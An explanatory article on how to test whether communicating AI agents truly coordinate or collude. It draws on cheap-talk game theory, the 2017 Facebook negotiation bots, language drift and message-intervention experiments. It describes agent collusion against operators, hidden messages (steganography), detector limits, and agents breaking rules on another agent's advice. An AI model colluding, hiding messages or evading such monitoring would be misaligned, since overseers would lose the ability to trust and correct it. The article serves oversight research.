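# How to tell whether AI agents that talk to each other are coordinating or only performing coordination

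## What separates coordinating from talking about coordinating?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands, casting votes or publishing posts, as well as writing text. Developers often run several agents at once and give them a message channel (a group chat, a shared file, a public forum) so that they can divide the work and share what they find. Their messages can read much like a human team's planning, but that doesn't establish that the agents are working together. This question has come up about the negotiation bots that Facebook researchers trained in 2017, the agents on Moltbook, a social network that claimed more than a million registered agent accounts (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*), and the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

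Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another in a way that serves a shared aim. Performed coordination is text that describes joint planning but does not guide what the agents do. Collusion is coordination by some of the agents towards an aim that the system's operator did not approve. An overseer who confuses performed coordination with collusion could shut down a harmless system or let real collusion continue.

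### One exchange, four histories

Suppose a firm gives two agents, A and B, 200 invoices to check for errors. A writes in their chat that it will take the odd-numbered invoices and proposes that B take the even ones, and B agrees. They write nothing else, and at least four different sequences of events are consistent with this exchange.

Suppose agents A and B agree in a chat that A will check the odd-numbered invoices in a folder and B the even-numbered ones. They may then do what they agreed, so that B, which was about to start at invoice 1, starts at invoice 2 and skips every other file because of A's message. Or they may agree and then both check every invoice. A model that has learned from human writing, where colleagues often make such agreements, can produce one without any later step depending on it. The operator may also have already assigned the odd numbers to A and the even numbers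 to B in their separate instructions, in which case the work matches the chat but would have been the same without it. Or a person may have typed both messages, perhaps to liven up a demonstration.

Even if a person wrote the lines in the channel, B might still have read and followed them. So three questions need separate evidence, though reports about agents often merge them.

Who wrote the message? Account records and server logs bear on this, and the style of the text hardly does.

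Messages help agents coordinate only if they change someone's behaviour. Testing this requires comparing what the receiver did with what it would have done without the message. Researchers call such an effect positive listening, and they distinguish it from positive signalling, a statistical link between an agent's messages and what that agent sees or does. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that a receiver may ignore even an informative message.

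Coordination requires that the agents' behaviour serve a shared aim. Suppose A falsely reports the odd-numbered invoices as finished, so that B checks only the even ones while A sits idle. A's message changed what B did, but the two were not pursuing anything together.

### Talk against action

A cruder method sorts cases only by whether the agents talked about a joint plan and whether they acted jointly. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an audit of collusion that scores messages and actions separately. The paper's names for the kinds of collusion are in brackets below, next to the harmless invoice example.

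| | Joint action | No joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of a joint plan | A and B agree on odd and even, and each checks its half (direct collusion) | A and B agree, then both start from the top (attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper") |
| No such talk | A and B split the folder without a word about it in the chat (hidden collusion) | Each agent works alone |

The grid is useful mainly because it keeps an observer from inferring one column from the other. It does not show what caused what, because the agents whose operator assigned the halves in advance fall in the same cell as the agents who divided the folder by talking.

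Talk without action is sometimes performance, but Nakamura and colleagues mention other reasons why a plan may not be carried out: the agents coordinate badly, the actions they need are not available, or a safeguard blocks them. Agents that tried and failed are more worrying than agents that were only producing the expected sort of text, because more skill or wider permissions could move the former into the cell for direct collusion. Action without talk also has several possible causes. The agents may have used a channel that the observer cannot see, hidden a message in innocent-looking text, or made matching choices only because they are copies of one model.

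### Cheap talk

An agreement between two agents is sometimes evidence that they will act on it. But the messages agents exchange are usually what economists call cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". According to *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), such talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but it has an indirect effect when listeners respond to it.

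In their example, a firm must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Her ability is high or low with equal probability, and only she knows which. If she has high ability and gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and the firm 1. If she has low ability and gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and the firm 3. If the job doesn't match her ability, both receive 0. If Sally reports her ability truthfully and the firm believes her, the firm averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and Sally averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and she has no reason to lie.

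That is one equilibrium, a pattern in which neither side gains by changing only its own behavior. Game theorists call another one babbling. The firm ignores what Sally says and always offers the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. Because the firm ignores her, Sally's words need not depend on her ability, and when they don't, the firm is right to ignore them. Her average falls to 0.5. Every game of cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium.

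Suppose an outsider overhears one conversation, in which Sally reports low ability and gets the undemanding job. That conversation could occur in either equilibrium. To tell which one it is, the outsider has to see whether the offer changes when Sally reports high ability. Similarly, an observer who sees two agents exchange messages once and then do what they said can't tell whether the messages affected what they did.

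Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium in this example absurd, because people who share a language start from a word's usual meaning and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. They base this claim on "confident introspection". Language models share a language too, but introspection about people is weak evidence about models, so whether an agent's messages inform anyone needs to be measured in each case.

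Incentives also matter. If Sally wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability, she would always claim to be able, and the firm would learn nothing from her. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general rule that talk can be informative when the interests of sender and receiver overlap at least partly, but not when they are directly opposed. Farrell studied an intermediate case, in which firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and found that cheap talk lets them coordinate partly but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Two agents have this kind of conflict if both score better by taking the easier half of a job.

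### Bratman's account of acting together

Agents whose messages change each other's behaviour may still not be acting together. The most influential account of what more is needed is the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 account of "shared cooperative activity". *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?* (Carpenter, 2009) illustrates them with two people going to lunch. They have to coordinate when and where to meet. If one doesn't know where the restaurant is, the other should help. Neither may leave for better company, at least not without apologising. Bratman also requires that each person intend the activity to go ahead by way of "meshing subplans", individual plans that can all succeed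 together, and that both know they each intend this.

These conditions describe human minds. But in a later restatement, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman offers them only as sufficient conditions and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. An observer of AI agents can therefore ask whether something serves that function, and look for an observable proxy for each condition.

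To test for mutual responsiveness, the observer changes what one agent writes or does, checks whether the other adjusts, and then repeats the test with the roles reversed. For example, if A reports that it cannot open invoices 51 to 99, the observer checks whether B changes how it works through the folder. A positive result is necessary for coordination but far from proof of it. Bratman uses an example from Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of joint action, in which strangers on a crowded sidewalk constantly respond to one another to avoid colliding but are not walking together.

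An obvious proxy for commitment to a joint activity is follow-through, meaning that an agent later takes the actions it agreed to. Developmental psychologists found a sharper one, which is trying to re-engage a partner who stops. In Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, an adult played games and solved problems with 32 children aged 18 or 24 months, then stopped for 15 seconds partway through. Every child tried at least once to re-engage him, but none of the three chimpanzees that did the same tasks ever did.

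This evidence is open to doubt, because a child may want the adult back only as a tool for getting the toy. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, tested this possibility with games that the child either could or could not physically play without the partner. The partner stopped playing because she was either unable or unwilling to continue. Children aged 27 months gestured to encourage her in 33% of the interruptions when she was unable and in 19% when she was unwilling. Whether they needed her made no detectable difference (25% against 27%), which counts against the idea that they saw her only as a tool.

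The design carries over to agents quite easily. An experimenter can pause B halfway through the folder and record whether A asks about B, waits, takes over B's files or carries on as before. The experimenter does this once when A can't finish without B's half and once when it can.

Agents show commitment to mutual support by helping a partner do its part. Bratman's example is helping a travelling companion with the luggage. B might stop its own checking to send A the contents of a file that A cannot open, and this is stronger evidence of commitment if it takes time from a task for which B alone gets the credit.

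Meshing is the easiest feature to observe, because an observer only has to see that the two halves cover the folder without overlap. It is also the easiest to overrate. Carpenter notes that two people's sub-plans can mesh completely without any joint action, if the two did not intend the meshing and know of it together. The operator who assigned odd and even numbers in advance would produce perfect meshing even if the agents did not coordinate.

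### Does the intention matter?

A philosopher may object that none of these observations establishes coordination itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents a case from John Searle. People scattered about a park each run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle locates the difference in their intentions because their outward behaviour is the same. If he is right, the same behaviour can come from different intentions, so a log of what agents wrote and did cannot show that they shared one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they infer collusion from behaviour and not from intent.

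Yao, who writes about legal liability when a person works with an AI agent, accepts much of the objection. In Yao's view, current systems form no shared intentions and create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Yao still recommends that courts work from the log of the interaction, because a user's intent is hard to prove and nobody can yet read a network's internals well enough for a trial.

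An overseer of several agents can also reply that the job is mostly to predict effects, such as whether the agents will do damage and whether cutting their channel or replacing one agent would stop them. Searle's case is less troubling for this purpose than it looks, because his runners behave alike only under the conditions he describes. Without the rain, the picnickers would stay where they are and the dancers would still run. Somebody who can rerun the afternoon under different conditions is much better placed to tell the two groups apart than a spectator who sees it once. Agents are also far easier to rerun than people.

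This reply has a limit, because two agents might behave innocently under every condition anyone tests and still collude under one that nobody tested. In that case, their intention, or whatever plays that role in the model, would help predict what they do. That is a reason to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold set by its user. Recall is the share of true cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent ones. Suppose a detector scores four conversations between colluding agents at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five innocent conversations at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four true cases and one of the five innocent ones, so recall is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering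 the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a true case and an innocent one. The true cases at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five innocent ones, the case at 0.6 outscores four, and the case at 0.3 outscores three. That makes 17 pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 0.85.

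A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm when collusion is rare. Suppose 20 conversations in 10,000 are collusive and the threshold stays at 0.5. At the same true positive rate (75%) and false positive rate (20%), the detector catches 15 of the 20 but flags 1,996 of the 9,980 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

### Kinds of test

Researchers can put agents that talk about coordinating to several kinds of test:

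- They alter or block a message and see whether its receiver acts differently.
- They compare what the agents agreed to do with what the agents then did.
- They compare the agents' joint behaviour with that of similar agents that cannot communicate, since copies of one model may make the same choice independently.
- They search ordinary-looking text for a second message that the sender has hidden in it, a practice called steganography.
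- They train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input, to detect properties such as deception or collusion.
- They check whether an agent treats its situation as fiction, in which case it may write out a plot that it would not carry out in earnest.

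## What were Facebook's negotiation bots doing in 2017?

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech described chatbots that bargained with each other over books, hats and balls. In some training runs the bots' English turned into strings that people could not follow, and the researchers changed the set-up to stop it. By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. The episode is a good first case because the bots played for points, so we can compare what they said with how they scored.

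### The bargaining task

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues gave two bots a pool of five to seven items to divide. Each bot had private values for the three kinds of item, set so that the whole pool was worth 10 points to it. With two books, one hat and three balls, for example, one bot might get 1 point for each book, 5 for the hat and 1 for each ball, while the other gets 2 for each book, 0 for the hat and 2 for each ball. If the first takes the hat and the books and the second takes the balls, they score 7 and 6.

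When one bot marked the negotiation as finished, each separately recorded who got what. Both scored zero if their records differed, or if they gave up without a deal, which the rules allowed after ten turns. So the bots competed for points, and their only shared goal was to record the same split.

The bots first learned by imitating people. The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other, and collected 5,808 dialogues. From these, a neural network learned to predict each next word from the player's values and the conversation so far, and to predict the final split. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. To make it bargain harder, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a bot plays many negotiations and an algorithm makes the words it used in the successful ones more likely.

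### Why the wording drifts

The score arrives only at the end of a negotiation, so the algorithm has to spread the credit over all the words the bot wrote. In this experiment each word received

0.95^k × (score − average score),

where k is the number of words between it and the end of the dialogue. Suppose a bot that averages 5 points gets 8. Its last word earns a credit of 3, and a word ten places earlier earns about 1.8. If the bot happened to write "i i" where a person would write "I", the stray "i" gets its share too and becomes slightly more likely next time. Nothing in the formula refers to English.

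Whether such slips accumulate depends on the bot's partner. A partner that learned only from people and has stopped learning handles human-sounding messages best, so a bot that strays from English will tend to get worse deals, and training pushes it back. A partner that is still learning can adapt to the slip. Then "i i" works as well as "I", and the next slip can take the bots further from English. After thousands of conversations, they can be a long way from English without having lost any points.

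Lewis and colleagues mention the result only briefly, writing that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained why to the magazine Fast Company: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Snopes reprinted the remark.

The remedy was to train only one bot, keeping its partner as a frozen copy of the imitation model, and to give the learner one update from the human dialogues after every four updates from reward. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages the bot had not seen. The retrained bot reached a deal in 89.9% of its negotiations with the imitation bot, and in 94.4% when it could also simulate how the conversation might continue. Pairs of people reached a deal in 80.1% of their negotiations.

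Even when the bots stayed in English, they did not always use words with their usual meaning. The strongest bot sometimes opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had picked up a pattern from the human dialogues, where such words usually come near the end and partners rarely keep haggling afterwards. Anyone who counted these phrases in the logs as agreements would have been misled.

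### Did the strange strings mean anything?

In June 2017, Adrienne LaFrance published one of the drifted conversations in The Atlantic. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reprints her article. One bot, Bob, writes "i can i i everything else". The other, Alice, answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me". The number of "i"s in Bob's later lines varies, with a maximum of five in "you i i i i i everything else", while Alice's lines hardly change.

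A spokesperson for the lab told LaFrance that conversations like this one, which looks like a breakdown, sometimes still ended in a successful negotiation. Nobody published how often, and the deal rates above are for the bots that kept to English. If some pairs did close deals this way, the press was right that the bots had an odd way of talking that could serve their task. It was wrong to treat it as secret or alarming. The bots' score did not depend on whether humans could read their messages, and the researchers could see every message.

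There seems to be no published test of whether the strings carried information. Batra gave an illustration in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) interprets "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, with the rest for the partner. But that line contains five "i"s, and nothing in the transcript shows why only the last three should count. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, the linguist Mark Liberman found the exchange strikingly like Google Translate's output for certain kinds of nonsense. If he is right, the repetition may be an artifact of the network rather than a way of expressing numbers.

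Even a deal does not prove that the bots reached it through their messages. Both bots can see the pool of items, so they might have learned a fixed rule, such as the first to write gets the balls and the other gets the rest. They would then agree every time, whatever they wrote.

To rule this out, an experimenter could train both bots until they drift, keep the pool and Bob's values fixed, change only Alice's values, and look at the split that Bob records. Bob has access to Alice's values only through Alice's messages, so if Bob's recorded split shifts with those values over many runs, the messages carry information. A finer test would edit a single message from three "i"s to four and check whether one more item changes hands, as it would in Batra's illustration. Lewis and colleagues released their code, so the experiment would not be hard to run.

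### How a changed setting became a shutdown

In its 14 June post announcing the research, Facebook wrote that two learning bots had "developed their own language for negotiating" and that the researchers had therefore frozen one of them. The quoted phrase later caused the trouble, but the supposed emergency had ended more than six weeks before newspapers reported it.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) reprints a timeline by the fact-checking site BOOM. On 14 July Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, ran an article headlined "AI is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" The article itself was fairly sober and reported that Facebook had chosen to require plain English. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential risk, and on 24 and 25 July he and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled about it in public.

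From 29 July, other sites copied the Bob and Alice lines from the Co.Design article and compared the bots to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. The Indian news agency IANS then reported that the incident came just days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, and most of the Indian press took the story from IANS. In *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, McKay (2017) collected headlines, including one in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI".

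The researchers rejected the alarmed coverage but acknowledged stopping some experiments. Lewis told Snopes that "the project hasn't been shut down", but that when the bots were not using English words as people do, "we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. A Facebook spokesperson told Rash (2017, *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*) that a private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". Batra objected that, by the headlines' standard, any AI researcher who stops a job on a machine is shutting down AI.

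Even Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, told BOOM that he understood the bots had been reprogrammed, which had "probably" meant shutting them down for a moment. The word "shutdown" was therefore defensible in a trivial sense, but the press added fear as the motive. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) kept its headline but now carries a note that the researchers did not act out of fear.

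### Later research on language drift

Researchers call the phenomenon language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a slow loss of a language's grammar and meaning when agents are trained only to complete a task.

The two losses can happen separately. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports experiments in which agents had to pass a sentence on through an intermediate language. Rewarding them for text that a language model scored as natural preserved some of the grammar, but the words still lost their intended meanings, as "Deal" did when a counter-offer followed it. Training on the task reward alone also produced flat and repetitive word choices, which gives some support to Liberman's suspicion about "to me to me".

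*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a proof of why reward permits drift. It studies a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the setup resembles the bargaining game, with the reasoning in place of the messages and the answer in place of the deal. The paper measures drift as the average KL divergence between human text and the model's text. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit. If only the answer earns reward, the model can keep or improve its score while the text before the answer drifts arbitrarily far from human language. Training by imitation limits the drift to a finite amount, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples.

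Training that permits drift does not necessarily cause it. Sullivan and Koller trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics, some by imitation and some by reward. They then showed other models progressively longer pieces of each model's reasoning, without the question, and had them guess its answer. The reasoning of the reward-trained Llama and Gemma was harder to follow than that of their imitation-trained counterparts. Qwen showed practically no difference, because it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer.

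The same guessing test could be used on Bob and Alice. A third model would read the messages without the values and guess the split. If it did better than a model that sees only the pool, that would show that the strings carry information. If it didn't, the strings might still carry information, because separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another when they had learned from reward. Another test would be to delete the strings and see whether the bots do worse. Sullivan and Koller cite experiments by Jose in which removing the unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered the models' performance, so the models were apparently using text that looked like nonsense to people.

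It is less clear whether keeping language readable has to reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. But their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the wording, so a model that answers better than people do has already drifted. They reply that if a model produced the wrong reasoning typical of people and then gave right answers, the meaning of that reasoning would have changed. This seems unconvincing as a claim about legibility, and they have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment. Lu and colleagues got both less drift and better task completion by repeatedly copying an agent, training the copy on the task, and having the original learn by imitating the copy's output.

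Odd wording can also be an efficient response to a limit on messages. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents handled a simulated emergency in which each knew different things and communication was rationed. When they could review their performance afterwards, capable models developed codes that were not English. The codes had rules for forming new expressions, and newly added agents could learn them. A newcomer could hardly learn a code with no regular link between form and meaning, so this learning is much better evidence that the messages carried information than anything that survives from 2017.

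### GibberLink and the secret language of 2026

A video that spread in February 2025 shows two voice agents discussing a hotel booking, discovering that both are AIs, and switching to electronic chirps. Pidkuiko (2025) wrote in *Two AI Agents on a Phone Call Realize They're Both AI* that the agents "decided to switch". He and Boris Starkov had built the demonstration, GibberLink, at a hackathon held by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The company promotes it in *Gibberlink* as "AI's secret language".

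According to *Gibberlink*, a description on OpenAI's developer forum, the makers gave each agent a software tool for switching to chirps. They told it to call the tool once it realised that the other party was an AI and that party had confirmed the switch. The chirps come from ggwave, an existing open-source program that encodes data as sound, so anyone who runs ggwave can decode them. The agents did not invent the code or use it to hide anything. They did coordinate in a modest, scripted way, since one changed channel only after the other had agreed.

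In September 2026, Euronews repeated the old headline with *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The AI company Emergence had followed eight small populations of agents in simulated worlds. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) recounts that the agents adopted expressions that nobody had told them to invent or rewarded them for. For instance, "The ledger remembers" came to mean that past actions would count against you. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the phrase was used more than five thousand times. "Secret" is a poor description, since people can explain what the phrase means. Its spread shows that agents picked up wording from one another, but not that any of them behaved more carefully after reading it.

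Strange wording is therefore not evidence for or against coordination. Agents that depend on each other's messages can produce it, and so can a network stuck in a loop. Plain wording isn't evidence either way. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 got real work done in an odd shorthand, and the Moltbook posts that called for a private agent language were in ordinary English.

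## Does a message change what its receiver does?

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of simple agents and tested whether their messages affected the receiver. The messages predicted what the sender would do next, and by several measures then in use, the agents were communicating. In roughly nine games out of ten, however, the message made almost no difference to the agent that received it.

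### Measuring signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues say an agent shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank message would. Most of the measures they reviewed captured only positive signalling, the link between an agent's messages and what it sees or does.

One of these is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

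Σ p(a, m) × ln[ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of the sender's action and message, and includes nothing about the receiver. The probabilities are frequencies over many games. The result, in nats, is how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. A sender that says "L" half the time and "R" half the time, and always goes where it said, scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A sender whose words have nothing to do with its moves scores 0.

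Lowe and colleagues proposed measuring listening with a score called the causal influence of communication. It uses the same sum, but *a* is now the receiver's action. The tester intervenes by holding one game fixed, giving the receiver each possible message in turn and recording how likely each action becomes, p(a|m). Multiplying this by p(m), the chance that the sender would send that message in that game, gives p(a, m). The score is the sum averaged over many games.

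Suppose a receiver hears "L" or "R" equally often and obeys 90% of the time. It hears "L" and goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and hears "L" and goes right with probability 0.05. The same holds for "R" with the directions reversed. Each message and each action has an overall probability of 0.5, so the influence is

2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

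If the receiver goes left half the time regardless of the message, all four combinations of message and action have probability 0.25. Each logarithm is then ln 1, so the influence is zero even if the sender is honest.

The tester has to work through one game at a time because a receiver may respond to the same word differently in different situations. Suppose half the games reward the agents for going the same way and half reward them for going opposite ways. A receiver that uses the messages well goes left after "L" in the first kind of game and right in the second. Pooled over all games, it goes left after "L" exactly half the time and appears to ignore the message. An older measure called instantaneous coordination pools the games, so it would not detect this receiver's response to messages.

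The new measure can also miss a message's influence. If the sender would always send the same message in a given game, p(m) is 1 for that message and the sum is zero, even if the receiver follows every message. A tester can avoid this by giving every possible message equal weight.

### Informative messages that nobody used

In the experiment, two agents each chose one of two, four or eight actions, and a table of payoffs determined what each earned. Their interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, they took turns sending one symbol from a set of four, six or ten. When the table stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate and tended to settle on a single action, so the researchers drew new random payoffs each round to make each agent's partner harder to predict.

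The messages then became informative about the sender's next move. The researchers also trained agents whose messages they scrambled, replacing each one with a random symbol before delivery. Nothing a sender wrote could reach its partner, and yet speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Speaker consistency, in nats | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
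| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows point to the cause. Normally each agent was a single neural network whose shared layers fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. For the agent to choose well, the last shared layer has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. The message output takes its input from that layer, so it tends to produce different symbols for different actions even when its own weights are random. When the researchers used a separate network for messages, most of the relation between messages and actions disappeared.

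The influence scores agree, although they have to be measured from a floor above zero. The formula should give a message without effect a score of zero, but the lowest scores in the paper are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages, so the calculation apparently added a constant. In the two-action games the average score was 1.408, only 0.022 nats above the floor of 1.386. The receiver that obeys 90% of the time would score 0.37 nats above it. Scores were within 2% of the floor in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

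The agent ignored messages about its partner's next move because it already had that information. Both agents could see both sets of payoffs, and removing the message did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a separate network trained to predict the partner's action.

Agents that lack such information do use the messages they receive. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had four predators hunt prey on a grid. It took at least two predators to capture prey, and a predator that tried alone lost points. The predators could not see one another. They did much better with every type of message the researchers tried than with no messages. In another of the paper's games, five agents had to pull five different levers without seeing each other's choices, and agents without messages did little better than chance.

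Lowe and colleagues conjecture that signals the receiver doesn't use can arise wherever messages and actions share layers. This could plausibly happen in a language model, which writes its messages and picks its actions with one network, though their experiment used much smaller networks trained from scratch. In any case, an agent that announces a step and then takes it has shown only signalling, which is not evidence that the message changed what its receiver did.

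### How to intervene on a message

An experimenter can record everything up to the moment A's message reaches B, then restart B from that point many times, changing only the message. For the two agents that split the invoices, the most informative change is to swap "odd" and "even" in A's message. If B now takes the odd half, the message decided the split. If B still takes the even half, it got its assignment from somewhere else, such as the operator's instructions.

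Other substitutions answer narrower questions:

| What B receives in place of A's message | What it means if B behaves differently |
|---|---|
| The same message again | B varies by chance |
| Nothing | B used the message, or copes badly with an empty channel |
| Neutral text of the same length and format | The content mattered, beyond the arrival of some text |
| A's message from another job | B used details specific to this job |
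| A message that B wrote itself | A supplied something that B did not |
| The same message, but after B has acted | B was relying on the message at the time |

For agents that exchange numbers instead of words, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) adds random numbers with the same average and spread as real messages. Paraphrasing a message is more useful as a test for steganography because it keeps the open meaning and may destroy a hidden one.

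Cutting the channel is the simplest intervention and the easiest to misinterpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike their training inputs. An agent that has always received messages may fail when the experimenter sets them to zero, even if the messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one. Lazaridou and Baroni caution that even in this comparison, the channel may have helped because it made the network larger during training.

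Few people who test a commercial language model can retrain it, so they rely on replacing the message with substitutes such as neutral text. They should try more than one substitute, because an agent counts as positively listening if even one changes its action. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposes counting how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. If an agent starts work when any message arrives and waits when none does, only silence would change its action, whereas many alternatives would change the action of an agent that follows the details of its instructions.

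### Replacing messages between language models

In the most thorough test of this kind on language-model agents, *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), messages strongly affected what the receiver did. A coordinator advised an executor on office tasks, such as handling a payment. The executor could check the prerequisites and then proceed, proceed at once, or do nothing. Zhu scored each choice in a harmless version of the task and in one where proceeding at once broke the rules, for instance because a required approval was missing.

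Zhu kept the coordinator's message fixed and either delivered it, hid it or replaced it with a neutral text in the same format. In teams of four agents, the executor broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral text and 1.0% with no message. The real message also helped the executor in the harmless version, where it completed 96.5% of tasks, compared with 65.9% with the neutral text and 55.9% with no message. Testing only the real message against no message would have overstated the effect of its content, because the neutral text raised both rates without containing any advice.

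A follow-up split the cases by what the coordinator had advised and found that the executors almost always followed the advice. Of 219 messages that recommended going straight ahead, 218 led to a violation, compared with 21 when Zhu replaced them with neutral text. The 713 messages that recommended checking first led to no violations, compared with 39 with neutral text.

When Zhu changed only the sender's name, the executor chose a different action in 60 of 959 cases (6.3%). This is about what chance would produce, because 14 of 192 prompts (7.3%) also led to a different action at least once when Zhu reran them unchanged. Without the reruns, the 60 changes could have been mistaken for an effect of the sender's name.

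In another set of tasks, the executor could learn where to look up a prerequisite only from the message. Delivering the message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%, and a message with the wrong location led to success in one of 240 attempts. Because Zhu designed these tasks to make the message indispensable, the 74-point gain is not an estimate of how much messages contribute to ordinary work.

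#### Content or mere presence

In other experiments, agents reacted to a message without using much of its content. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played simple games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. Agents switched their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. This drop alone doesn't show that the agents used the messages to agree on a stable plan.

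The researchers then replayed recorded games, replacing the partner's latest message with other texts. For the model Falcon, irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, and the partner's real message reduced it by 4.4. For Qwen, the real message reduced switching more than irrelevant text did (12.9 points against 7.4), so its content mattered. But Qwen's own message, relabelled as its partner's, had about the same effect as the real one (13.1 points). Both players were copies of one model in a symmetrical game, so their messages were probably much alike, and neither had any private facts to pass on. The replay changed only the latest message, so it cannot rule out a lasting effect from earlier ones.

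Even random messages can change what agents do. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange only lists of numbers before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Mistral agents with cooperative personalities cooperated at least 85% of the time in most conditions. When the researchers fed them random numbers from outside, the rate fell to about 60%.

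Which random numbers the agents received had no detectable effect on their actions. The researchers tested whether a receiver's action was related to the most frequent number in the message, and compared the result with the same measure after shuffling messages between games. For the random numbers, none of 53 tests on single-round games was significant. For numbers that agents had written to communicate, 21 of 60 tests were significant, compared with about three expected by chance. A similar share, 23 of 57, was significant for numbers that agents had written without any instruction to communicate.

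This is evidence of listening without deliberate signalling, but it is weaker than Zhu's because these tests look for a correlation and do not edit the agents' messages. The second agent writes after seeing the first agent's numbers. If the second agent echoes those numbers and the first agent acts in line with its own message, the first agent's action will match the message it received even if it ignored that message.

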